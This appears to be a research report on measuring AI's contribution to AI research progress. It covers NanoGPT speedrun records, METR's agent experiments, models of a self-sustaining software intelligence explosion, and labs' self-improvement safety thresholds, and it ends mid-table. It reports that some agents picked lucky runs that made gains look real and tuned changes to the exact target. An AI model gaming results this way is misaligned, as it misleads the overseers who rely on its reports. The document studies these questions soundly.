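| AlphaEvolve, better scheduling | 0.007 | 2 | Idle computing capacity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, faster text generation | 0.140 | 46 | Cost of running models |
| Total | 0.157 | 52 | |

If all three gains had counted towards a single year of 3x progress, the rate without them would have been 2.6x. This greatly overstates their contribution, because it combines results from two companies and two years, and most of the total comes from running models. Only the kernel shortened training, probably by performing the same multiplication faster without reducing the number of operations. If algorithmic efficiency is measured only by the number of operations, the published gains at the frontier add up to almost nothing.

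### The race to match GPT-2

Public contests to match GPT-2 provide cleaner data, because the target stays fixed and every record comes with a date, an author and the code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They can change the model's design, the training method and the software, but not the data or the chips.

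Training times vary between machines, so competitors first rerun the previous record, then subtract their improvement over that rerun from the official time. One competitor's rerun of the 86.10-second record took 86.74 seconds. A new method reduced this to 86.22 seconds, an improvement of 0.52 seconds, so the new record was 85.58 seconds.

METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup, or about 6.6x a year. Much of this was catching up, because early competitors mostly brought in techniques that other researchers had already published. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an original idea. From January 2025 to April 2026, the time fell by 57%, a speedup of 2.0x a year.

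Extending the series back to the original GPT-2 gives the 700-fold fall from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Parker Whitfill's figure measures training time on fixed hardware, so it includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from software that uses the chips better. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both put the rate at only 1.6x to 1.7x a year when measured by the number of operations, which would be 27x to 41x over the seven years. Gundlach gets about 2.2x a year when he includes better data and better ways of using it.

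In the contest, run time fell only slightly more than the number of operations. Gundlach estimates that changes other than reducing operations contributed a speedup of only about 1.1x over the whole contest, probably because the starting code was already well optimised. The record times are therefore a reasonable measure of algorithmic efficiency at this scale.

Most of the individual gains are small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (WR stands for world record) lists 16 changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds, for a total of about 28 seconds. But a one-second saving becomes a larger share of the run time as the record falls, from 0.6% of a 160-second run to 1.3% of an 80-second one.

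### Records by AI agents

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each alongside a human co-contributor:

| Record | AI system and its maker | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | Faster coordination between chips and a change to the network's shortcut connections |
| 60 | Locus, from Intology | Combined operations in the calculation of the loss |
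| 69 | Aster, from Aster Lab | Better memory access in a kernel |
| 72 | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

Cunningham and Shetty put the savings at about 1.2% for Hiverge and 0.9% for Locus. If Aster and Station saved about as much on average, the four records add up to 0.042 log points, or 5% of the contest's progress since January 2025. Without the four records, the rate would have been 1.9x a year instead of 2.0x.

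A single human invention, the Muon optimiser, contributed more than five times as much as that. Muon is a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and in 2024 it cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a log gain of 0.23. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

METR graded every record by how obvious the idea was, and none of the AI records reached the top two of its four grades. But shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21x of the 31x speedup, or nearly 90% on a log scale, so agents that find only such ideas could still contribute a lot. METR also warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records look much the same. Station even found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

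AI's share may have grown since then. METR had counted five AI records by August 2026. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June, a log gain of 0.028. The record in March was about 85.6 seconds, so this result accounted for 28% of the progress over roughly three months. But the overall pace in those months was only about 1.5x a year. AI seems to have contributed a larger share of the progress while progress slowed, although a few records over three months are weak evidence of a trend.

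A related project suggests how much an agent can find with very little compute. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, let an agent work for about two days on code that trains a GPT-2-level model. Each training run used a single H100 chip and took about five minutes. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5x a year, that is about six weeks of progress. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the code by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

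### What agents find for $10,000

Official records leave out the failed attempts, the cost and the amount of human direction. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT contest to measure what they could achieve alone, and compared them with people using an "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make the same progress, and below which the agent would make more.

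METR first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. Two leading competitors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that improved the time by 9.8% in total. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, and raised those estimates by 58% because the model had underestimated the work on the six known records. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

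Six AI models then started from record 78, set in March 2026, and could each spend up to $10,000 on running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it vanished when METR reran their solutions, because they had picked out lucky runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows the best two, with their horizons under three assumptions about what a 1% improvement costs when people make it:

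| Model | Speedup after rechecking | Horizon at $1,000 | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

METR's main estimate is that $10,000 of human work would have improved the time by 4%. The agents did worse partly because METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost. The human estimate excludes computing costs, which the competitors said were modest. A more economical setup would lower the agents' costs, but METR doubts it would increase their speedup.

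Some of the agents' gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speedups of 0.9% and 0.5%, or about five and three days of progress at the contest's pace since January 2025. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method for loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes that worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28.

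The experiment tests agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they help people. The starting code also included earlier AI improvements, which left less for new agents to find. An older starting record would have left more to find, but in METR's trial runs from record 12, set in 2024, agents reused later records they remembered from training. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements".

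### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why a cheap agent can improve on years of human work and then stall. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the higher branches. Their equation for the share of apples left on the tree is

remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and the agent can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

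Suppose the agent can reach a fifth of the apples (λ = 0.2) and finds those 20 times as fast as people do. With spending in thousands of dollars, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.05:

| Amount spent | Apples left, agent alone | Apples left, people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 87% | 95% |
| $2,000 | 83% | 90% |
| $4,400 | 80% | 80% |
| $10,000 | 80% | 61% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $4,400, where the two columns meet. A sensible buyer would switch to people sooner, after spending about $1,560, because beyond that point people find more apples for each additional dollar. People alone would have needed $3,440 to find as many apples as the agent found for $1,560, so the agent saves about $1,900.

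Running the same agent a second time adds almost nothing, since it has already found the optimisations it can. People then keep finding optimisations at their old rate. On a log scale, the series drops once and then returns to its previous slope, so one generation of agents doesn't produce a trend break.

Frequent releases of better models could blend these jumps into a steeper line. If six new models a year each found another 1.5% in savings, they would add 0.09 log points a year, enough to raise software progress from 3x to 3.3x a year. Raising it to 4x would require each model to find savings of nearly 5%.

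METR's runs only partly fit the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 soon stopped improving, as the model predicts, but the newer agents kept gaining a roughly constant amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. The newer agents may have been able to find a much larger share of the possible optimisations, or the limit on what an agent can find may be less sharp than the equation assumes. The model also leaves out the possibility that human discoveries let an agent find optimisations it couldn't have found before.

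Its estimates of that reach for March 2026 are loose, at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 is equivalent to 22 hours of work at METR's assumed wage.

Newer models seem to find larger improvements. The speedrun has a separate track in which competitors reduce the number of training steps by changing mainly the optimiser and its settings. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that two agents had used about 10,000 runs and around 14,000 chip-hours to lower the best result from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a reduction of only 2%. In a later comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives a best result of 3,018 steps for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2,726 for Claude Fable 5, which is nearly 10% fewer.

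The older Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 in May, so the conditions in the two tests evidently differed. A newer model may also have learned about later records during its training, as happened in METR's trial runs.

### A 52-fold speedup that does not carry over

Much larger gains appear in a test that Anthropic gives its own models. Each model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without AI chips, and has to make it run as fast as possible. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the average results:

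| Model | Date | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52x |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites the results as part of a broader case that AI is becoming able to automate AI engineering. The results are good evidence that the models have become better at this kind of task.

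The 52-fold gain does not apply to frontier training, mainly because the starting code was easy to improve, whereas frontier developers have already spent years removing the obvious waste from theirs. If it did apply, it would be worth 3.6 years of progress at 3x a year. Easy gains ran out quickly in the NanoGPT contest, where a 1% improvement cost about $200 of human labour before record 19 and $2,500 afterwards. By the time METR's agents joined at record 78, the most they could find was about as many good ideas as a person would have in two days.

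The speedups in the table also can't be added up across models, because each model starts from the same slow code. Mythos Preview's speedup is 1.7 times Opus 4.6's, so a developer that had already adopted Opus 4.6's improvements would gain at most about a factor of 1.7 from Mythos Preview's. The test measures running time on one processor, so some of the savings may come from using that processor better, which would leave the number of training operations unchanged.

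### Shares of the work

Companies' measures of how much research AI does include work that leaves no published record. On Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026. If people had to lead only the other 74%, the same staff could cover 1.35 times as much work. With the one-third weight on labour used earlier, that would raise research effort by about 11%. The increase would happen only once unless Claude's share kept growing.

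Even this calculation assumes that the work Claude leads is as valuable as the rest. If a company gives Claude its easiest work first, 26% of the work might produce much less than 26% of the progress. The 26% also includes tasks that people would not have bothered to do themselves.

The NanoGPT interviews show that the time an agent could save depends on the kind of work involved. For record 34, the competitor spent about 20 hours looking for an idea and three to five hours tuning it. An agent that took over all the tuning would have saved at most a fifth of the time. Record 38 was almost entirely tuning, so an agent might have done most of it. One competitor told METR that ideas, not compute, had been the bottleneck.

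Clark thinks that AI can go a long way without original ideas, because most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering and testing variations. The high share of shallow and moderate ideas in the speedrun supports this view. But AI systems still trailed human experts on PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models to do well on benchmarks. In spring 2026, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the models trained by human experts scored 51%.

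*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind mostly test software engineering and leave out the choice of which ideas to pursue. It proposes that companies also report how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided between uses, and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than people. None of these figures would measure efficiency gains directly, but a company that claimed a large AI contribution would have to show it in several of them.

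Naam found that the length of research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI has grown slowly, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. But task length doesn't measure how many tasks the agents do. Karpathy's agent found its 11% improvement through hundreds of short experiments, and a company could run thousands more of them even if its models couldn't finish longer tasks than before.

### Whether the gains are visible yet

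METR looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in seven public data series on optimisation, including the NanoGPT contest, the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train image classifiers. It found no clear acceleration in any of them. METR had AI agents collect and analyse the data and expects that some mistakes remain.

The same study found a sharp rise in discoveries of software vulnerabilities. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, researchers disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. AI was credited in 15 of the 36. So a large effect of AI on discovery can show up quickly in public data. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than for optimisations, or that optimisation is harder for current models.

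An AI system holds the latest confirmed record in the image-classifier contest. It cut the time by about 23%, a log gain of 0.26. That is much larger than any AI gain in the NanoGPT contest, but people had made gains of that size before.

In the NanoGPT contest, progress sped up in September 2025 after eight slow months. Only a few of the later records credit AI, but METR thinks it is conceivable that competitors used AI without saying so. If they did, counting only the records that credit AI would understate its contribution.

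AI-found gains are not yet visible in the aggregate rate of software progress, and the known gains are too small to show up there. Even if we could measure the rate in two periods as precisely as the narrowest published estimate for language models, the rates would have to differ by about 0.9 log points a year for us to distinguish the change from measurement error. A difference that large would take about 90 savings the size of AlphaEvolve's. The published record therefore rules out very little about what is happening inside the companies.

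The sum is too low because companies have good reason to keep their best discoveries secret, as Anthropic did with those behind Mythos Preview. It also leaves out the work that people finish sooner because an agent writes their code or checks their results.

Other errors make the sum too high. Companies announce successes more readily than failures, and METR's reruns show that some apparent gains are luck. Small-scale gains may also not carry over to frontier models. Gundlach cites the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, as saying that some of its innovations are unlikely to work in larger models. People might also have found the same improvements a few weeks later, in which case AI brought the gain forward without adding much to the year's total.

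Overlap between optimisations could matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four transformer improvements together, and adding the separate log gains would have overstated their combined log gain more than fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. A company could make that figure more reliable by training one model with its current recipe and another without the AI-found changes, then comparing the compute each needs to reach the same capability. Removing all the changes at once would account for overlap between their effects, and using large enough models would show whether the changes still help at scale.

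## Telling a temporary boost from a loop that sustains itself

Even if a company could prove that AI had sped up its research, the faster pace might not last. The acceleration sustains itself only if each efficiency gain produces enough extra research to bring the next gain sooner, without added people or chips.

### Three factors that must multiply to more than 1

Cunningham and colleagues write this as a condition:

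return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when the available AI models improve slightly. The response of capability to efficiency is how much better the models become when efficiency rises and training compute stays the same.

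Multiplying the three factors gives the result of one trip around the loop. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%, the better models add 0.5% to research effort, and the return to research is 1. The extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, with the gains shrinking each time and adding up to about 2%. If the better models had added 1.2% to research effort instead, each gain would be larger than the one before.

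We can call the product of the three factors the loop strength. It can be below 1 even if AI does all the research. It can also change over time, so a loop that sustains itself this year may fade later. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

### The 15% test

The paper's rough calibration assumes that efficiency and research effort both grow 3x a year, so the return to research is 1. Across published models, one more unit of log compute goes with about 6.5 more ECI points, the paper's measure of capability, and the calibration assumes the same for a unit of log efficiency. To bring the loop strength above 1, each ECI point must add 1 / 6.5 = 0.154 to the log of research effort, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would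 have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The gain per point is therefore ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

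The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If it is 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 1 / (2.1 × 6.5) = 0.073, or about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. It would be enough at any rate above about 7x a year, which is well inside Ho's range of 2x to 50x.

However, a rate of 10x and a response of 6.5 points are hard to reconcile with the index. Software progress of 10x would add 15 points a year and training compute growing 4.5x would add another 10, but the best scores have risen by only about 14 points a year. The response of 6.5 points is probably too high, like the earlier slope fitted to all models with known compute. The Llama families imply a response of about 4.0 points.

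| Software progress | Points per unit of log efficiency | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Index growth implied if compute grows 4.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 6.5 | 15% | 17 points a year |
| 10x a year | 6.5 | 7% | 25 points a year |
| 3x a year | 4.0 | 25% | 10 points a year |
| 10x a year | 4.0 | 12% | 15 points a year |

The combinations that come closest to the observed 14 points require a gain of 12% or 15% per point, both higher than 9%. The 7% threshold would fit the index only if training compute had hardly grown, and Ho's observations from early 2026 don't rule that out.

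### Why the 9% is uncertain

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, because it comes from an informal poll in which staff judged their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% per ECI point. The Anthropic poll was also about Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more than 16 points. On the other hand, one study found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. If that was also true at Anthropic, the improvement since then has been larger than fourfold.

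More importantly, the poll measured people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and experiment compute stays the same, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per ECI point is then only about 3%.

The share of research spending that goes to AI labour offers another check. If, as estimated earlier, an ECI point raises the quality of AI labour by 0.15 to 0.3 log units, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending for the effect on total effort to reach 0.154. With a share of 2%, an ECI point would add less than 1% to research effort. No company has published its share.

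These figures are averages, but the condition depends on the effect of the next point. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 17%, enough to pass the 15% test. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Some evidence for this doesn't rely on people judging their own productivity. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Both results suggest that AI is contributing more, but neither can be converted into a gain per ECI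 point.

### Simulating a boost and a closing loop

The law of motion introduced earlier, g_A = θ·Rᵃ·A⁻ᵇ, shows how a temporary boost would look in the data. We can reuse the example of the company whose research effort doubles overnight and then goes back to growing 3x a year, this time assuming that a new AI system causes the doubling.

When a and b are both 1, software progress jumps from 3x to 9x a year and then falls back, as before. When both are 0.3, the boost is smaller but lasts longer, because extra effort helps less at first and the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly.

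The last column of the table shows a closing loop with a strength of 1.3, with a and b again equal to 1. Here, nobody adds people or chips after the start, and all further growth in research effort comes from better AI.

| Time since the start | Effort doubles once, a = b = 1 | Effort doubles once, a = b = 0.3 | Closing loop, no added people or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 9x | 3.9x | 3x |
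| 6 months | 4.7x | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| 12 months | 3.7x | 3.6x | 5.1x |
| 24 months | 3.2x | 3.4x | 25x |

After six months, the smaller boost and the closing loop both give 3.7x a year, but the boost's rate is falling and the loop's is rising. An analyst who measured only the current rate could not tell them apart, even with perfect data.

Both boosts eventually make efficiency twice what it would otherwise have been, which puts developers about 7.6 months ahead. About three-quarters of that lead appears in the first year when a and b are 1, compared with 30% when they are 0.3.

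A loop too weak to sustain itself, with a strength below 1, can still produce a lasting trend break. Suppose the loop strength is 0.5 and growth in people and chips would support progress of 3x a year without the loop. The loop doubles the eventual effect of every gain, so the log growth rate settles at 1.10 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.20, or 9x a year, which is a slope ratio of 2. That pace continues as long as companies keep adding people and chips at the same rate. If they stopped, and a and b were 1, the rate would fall to about 2.8x within a year.

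### Growth spurts

AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50 + 5 = 55, a 1.8x efficiency gain. A second tenfold gain in the same process would reduce the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 1.09x.

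The loop weakens as AI improves the process it can help with. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the first tenfold gain, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, because the process now takes up 5 of the 55 units. Progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

Some parts of the system also have little room to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as fast. If it takes up a twentieth of the training time, like the one AlphaEvolve improved, even a perfect version would save only 2.5% of that time, or about eight days of progress if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be able to improve much more.

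The largest early gains will probably come from work whose results take little compute to check, such as making finished models run faster. Testing a new architecture takes much more compute. If AI speeds up only the first kind of work, progress could accelerate sharply for a while and then slow down.

Faster-running models could still strengthen the loop in another way, because the same chips could run more AI researchers, who may also improve training methods. This effect adds to the three-factor product, so the whole system could pass the threshold even when the main loop alone does not. METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests that the effect is currently weak, because agents got much less from additional spending than human researchers would have.

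### Accelerating on some tasks and not others

The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at other tasks. Those narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones, such as the skills most of the economy needs, keep improving at their old pace. If the rate of software progress doubles in log terms but each gain improves broad capabilities half as much, broad capabilities improve no faster than before.

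Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably also affect mathematics, programming and other work that computers can check easily. An index made up mostly of tests of such work could therefore show a strong trend break that people in other fields would hardly notice.

An acceleration limited to a narrow set of tasks might still spread to others. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with many tasks that are hard to test.

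### Whether automated research would set off an explosion

The calibration concerns today's AI systems, which assist people, but most of the dispute over a software intelligence explosion is about what would happen once AI could do all the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, make one of the strongest cases for explosive growth. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors.

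That model includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, so it doesn't show that software could accelerate by itself on a fixed stock of chips. It also doesn't conflict with the calibration's result that today's loop is too weak. Basil Halperin co-authored both papers.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examine what happens if companies automate research without adding experiment compute. They put the log growth rates of OpenAI's compute and staff at 1.3 and 0.85 a year, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute. Research effort then grows at 1.15 a year, and software progress of 3x a year implies a return to research effort of about 0.96. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency while experiment compute stays fixed, only the labour input grows. Labour has one-third of the weight,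 so the loop strength is one-third of the return, or 0.32.

After this correction, all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return fall below 1. With the same figures for effort, software progress would have to be about 32x a year for the loop to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill don't regard this as decisive, because both the data and the model are weak. For example, they count only the effort inside AI companies, which may make the estimated return too low.

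Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Both labour and the number of experiments then grow, so there is no reason to divide the return by three.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms do not make more of these possible. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run has already fallen over the past decade. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed. This is a good reply, though the few ideas that work at large scale may matter more than the many that researchers can test with little compute.

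The two sides also disagree about how well extra labour can replace compute. With equal weights on both, the standard equation sets a limit on how much faster research could go with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | No limit |

One estimate of this elasticity for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit the speedup to roughly 6x. Forethought considers any limit below 10x implausible for AI research, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. It expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hold research back only in the later stages of an explosion.

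Forethought also argues that manufacturing data are weak evidence about research by AI. In those data, the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply labour many thousands of times. The data also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. These are reasons to distrust the low estimates, but the higher range is based mostly on judgement.

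Another obstacle is that some algorithms help more at larger scales, so growth in training compute may have inflated estimates of the return to research. Forethought estimates that efficiency at a fixed, small scale doubles only every 13 months. At that rate, if effort grows 3x a year, the return is 0.58 and the 15% threshold rises to 26%.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency has no further effect once it equals compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

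But building ever larger models may have led developers to algorithms that work best at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount. Larger scales may also make new kinds of algorithm worth discovering. Forethought suggests that an explosion starting with training runs of 10³² FLOP could draw on ideas that are useless at 10²⁷. Better training data might also help, especially if AI can build the environments models practise in.

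In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says that studying software progress made him think an explosion less likely, though not impossible. He estimates about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year if AI automates research. Forethought's 2025 note gave a 10% to 40% chance of a similar gain in effective compute without new hardware. Ho's estimate falls within that range, though the two sides' arguments are further apart.

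Even with enough chips, a company may not be able to use millions of AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams making the same discovery are worth little more than one. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hired, because they would have to build and test each change before starting the next. AI research has similar delays, since some experiments depend on earlier results and a training run involves many steps that must happen in order.

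Trammell therefore extends the usual growth model to include the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research work. If this ability improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers, an explosion can proceed as the older models predict. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it keep rising, which would produce a clear and lasting trend break but no explosion.

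AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, but not to remove the limit. Individual AI researchers could also become more capable, which would speed up research even if their number stayed the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could keep shortening them. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but says past growth rates are not enough to predict when.

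He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work together before they mostly duplicate each other's efforts. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can grow.

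## How large and how lasting a break must be

Developers can respond to an acceleration before there is proof of a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for how much AI can speed up AI research before they must strengthen their safeguards. The thresholds differ in how large the speedup must be, what it is compared with and how long it must last.

### The developers' thresholds

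Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that the company can attribute to AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, both relative to 2024. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a research agent better than human scientists, or by producing a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

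That wording dates from April 2025 and may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that has sped up AI development to substantially above historical rates. The September 2025 version doesn't specify how many times faster development must be or how long the speedup must last.

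| Threshold | What must happen | Baseline | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | In its slope test, the company's earlier models | Sustained | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as an engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None stated | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
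| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time, or an agent outperforms human scientists | Progress in 2024 | Several months, for the faster pace | The same |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster | Historical rates | None stated | Google DeepMind |

If software progress started at 3x a year and accounted for all of the acceleration, a doubled pace would be 9x a year and a fivefold pace would be 243x.

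METR asked forecasters about a pace between these two in a pilot study published in August 2025. The forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, so that one year would bring as much progress as three years had before. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields.

A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical level would take effect too late. At five times the old pace, seven months bring almost three years of progress. The post also criticizes OpenAI for never defining a generation of improvement or "several months", and for involving outsiders in testing GPT-5.5 for the framework's other risks but not for self-improvement. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon passes two months,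 as judged by an independent body. This would limit capability instead of the pace of progress. A capability limit is easier to define but would not show whether AI caused the progress.

### An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to apply a precise limit to an imprecise estimate. In August 2026, the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

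METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's later estimate for Anthropic's capability index, a slope ratio of 1.9, is also hard to place above or below the threshold of 2, because its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error follows a bell curve on a log scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is roughly 40%. A company could defend either answer, so it matters a great deal who decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

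### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an analyst runs the two-line test on a capability index and the result is positive, indicating an acceleration. In simulations with no acceleration, the test gave a false positive 38% of the time. Suppose also that it detects 90% of real accelerations, and that the analyst thought there was a 10% chance of one before running the test.

Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would contain a real acceleration, and the test would detect 90 of them. It would also raise 342 false alarms among the other 900. So only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be real.

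The result depends on the starting probability and on how noisy the data are. The false-alarm rates of 14% and 54% in the table are the lowest and highest from the same simulations:

| Probability before the alarm | After it, if 14% of quiet periods give an alarm | If 38% do | If 54% do |
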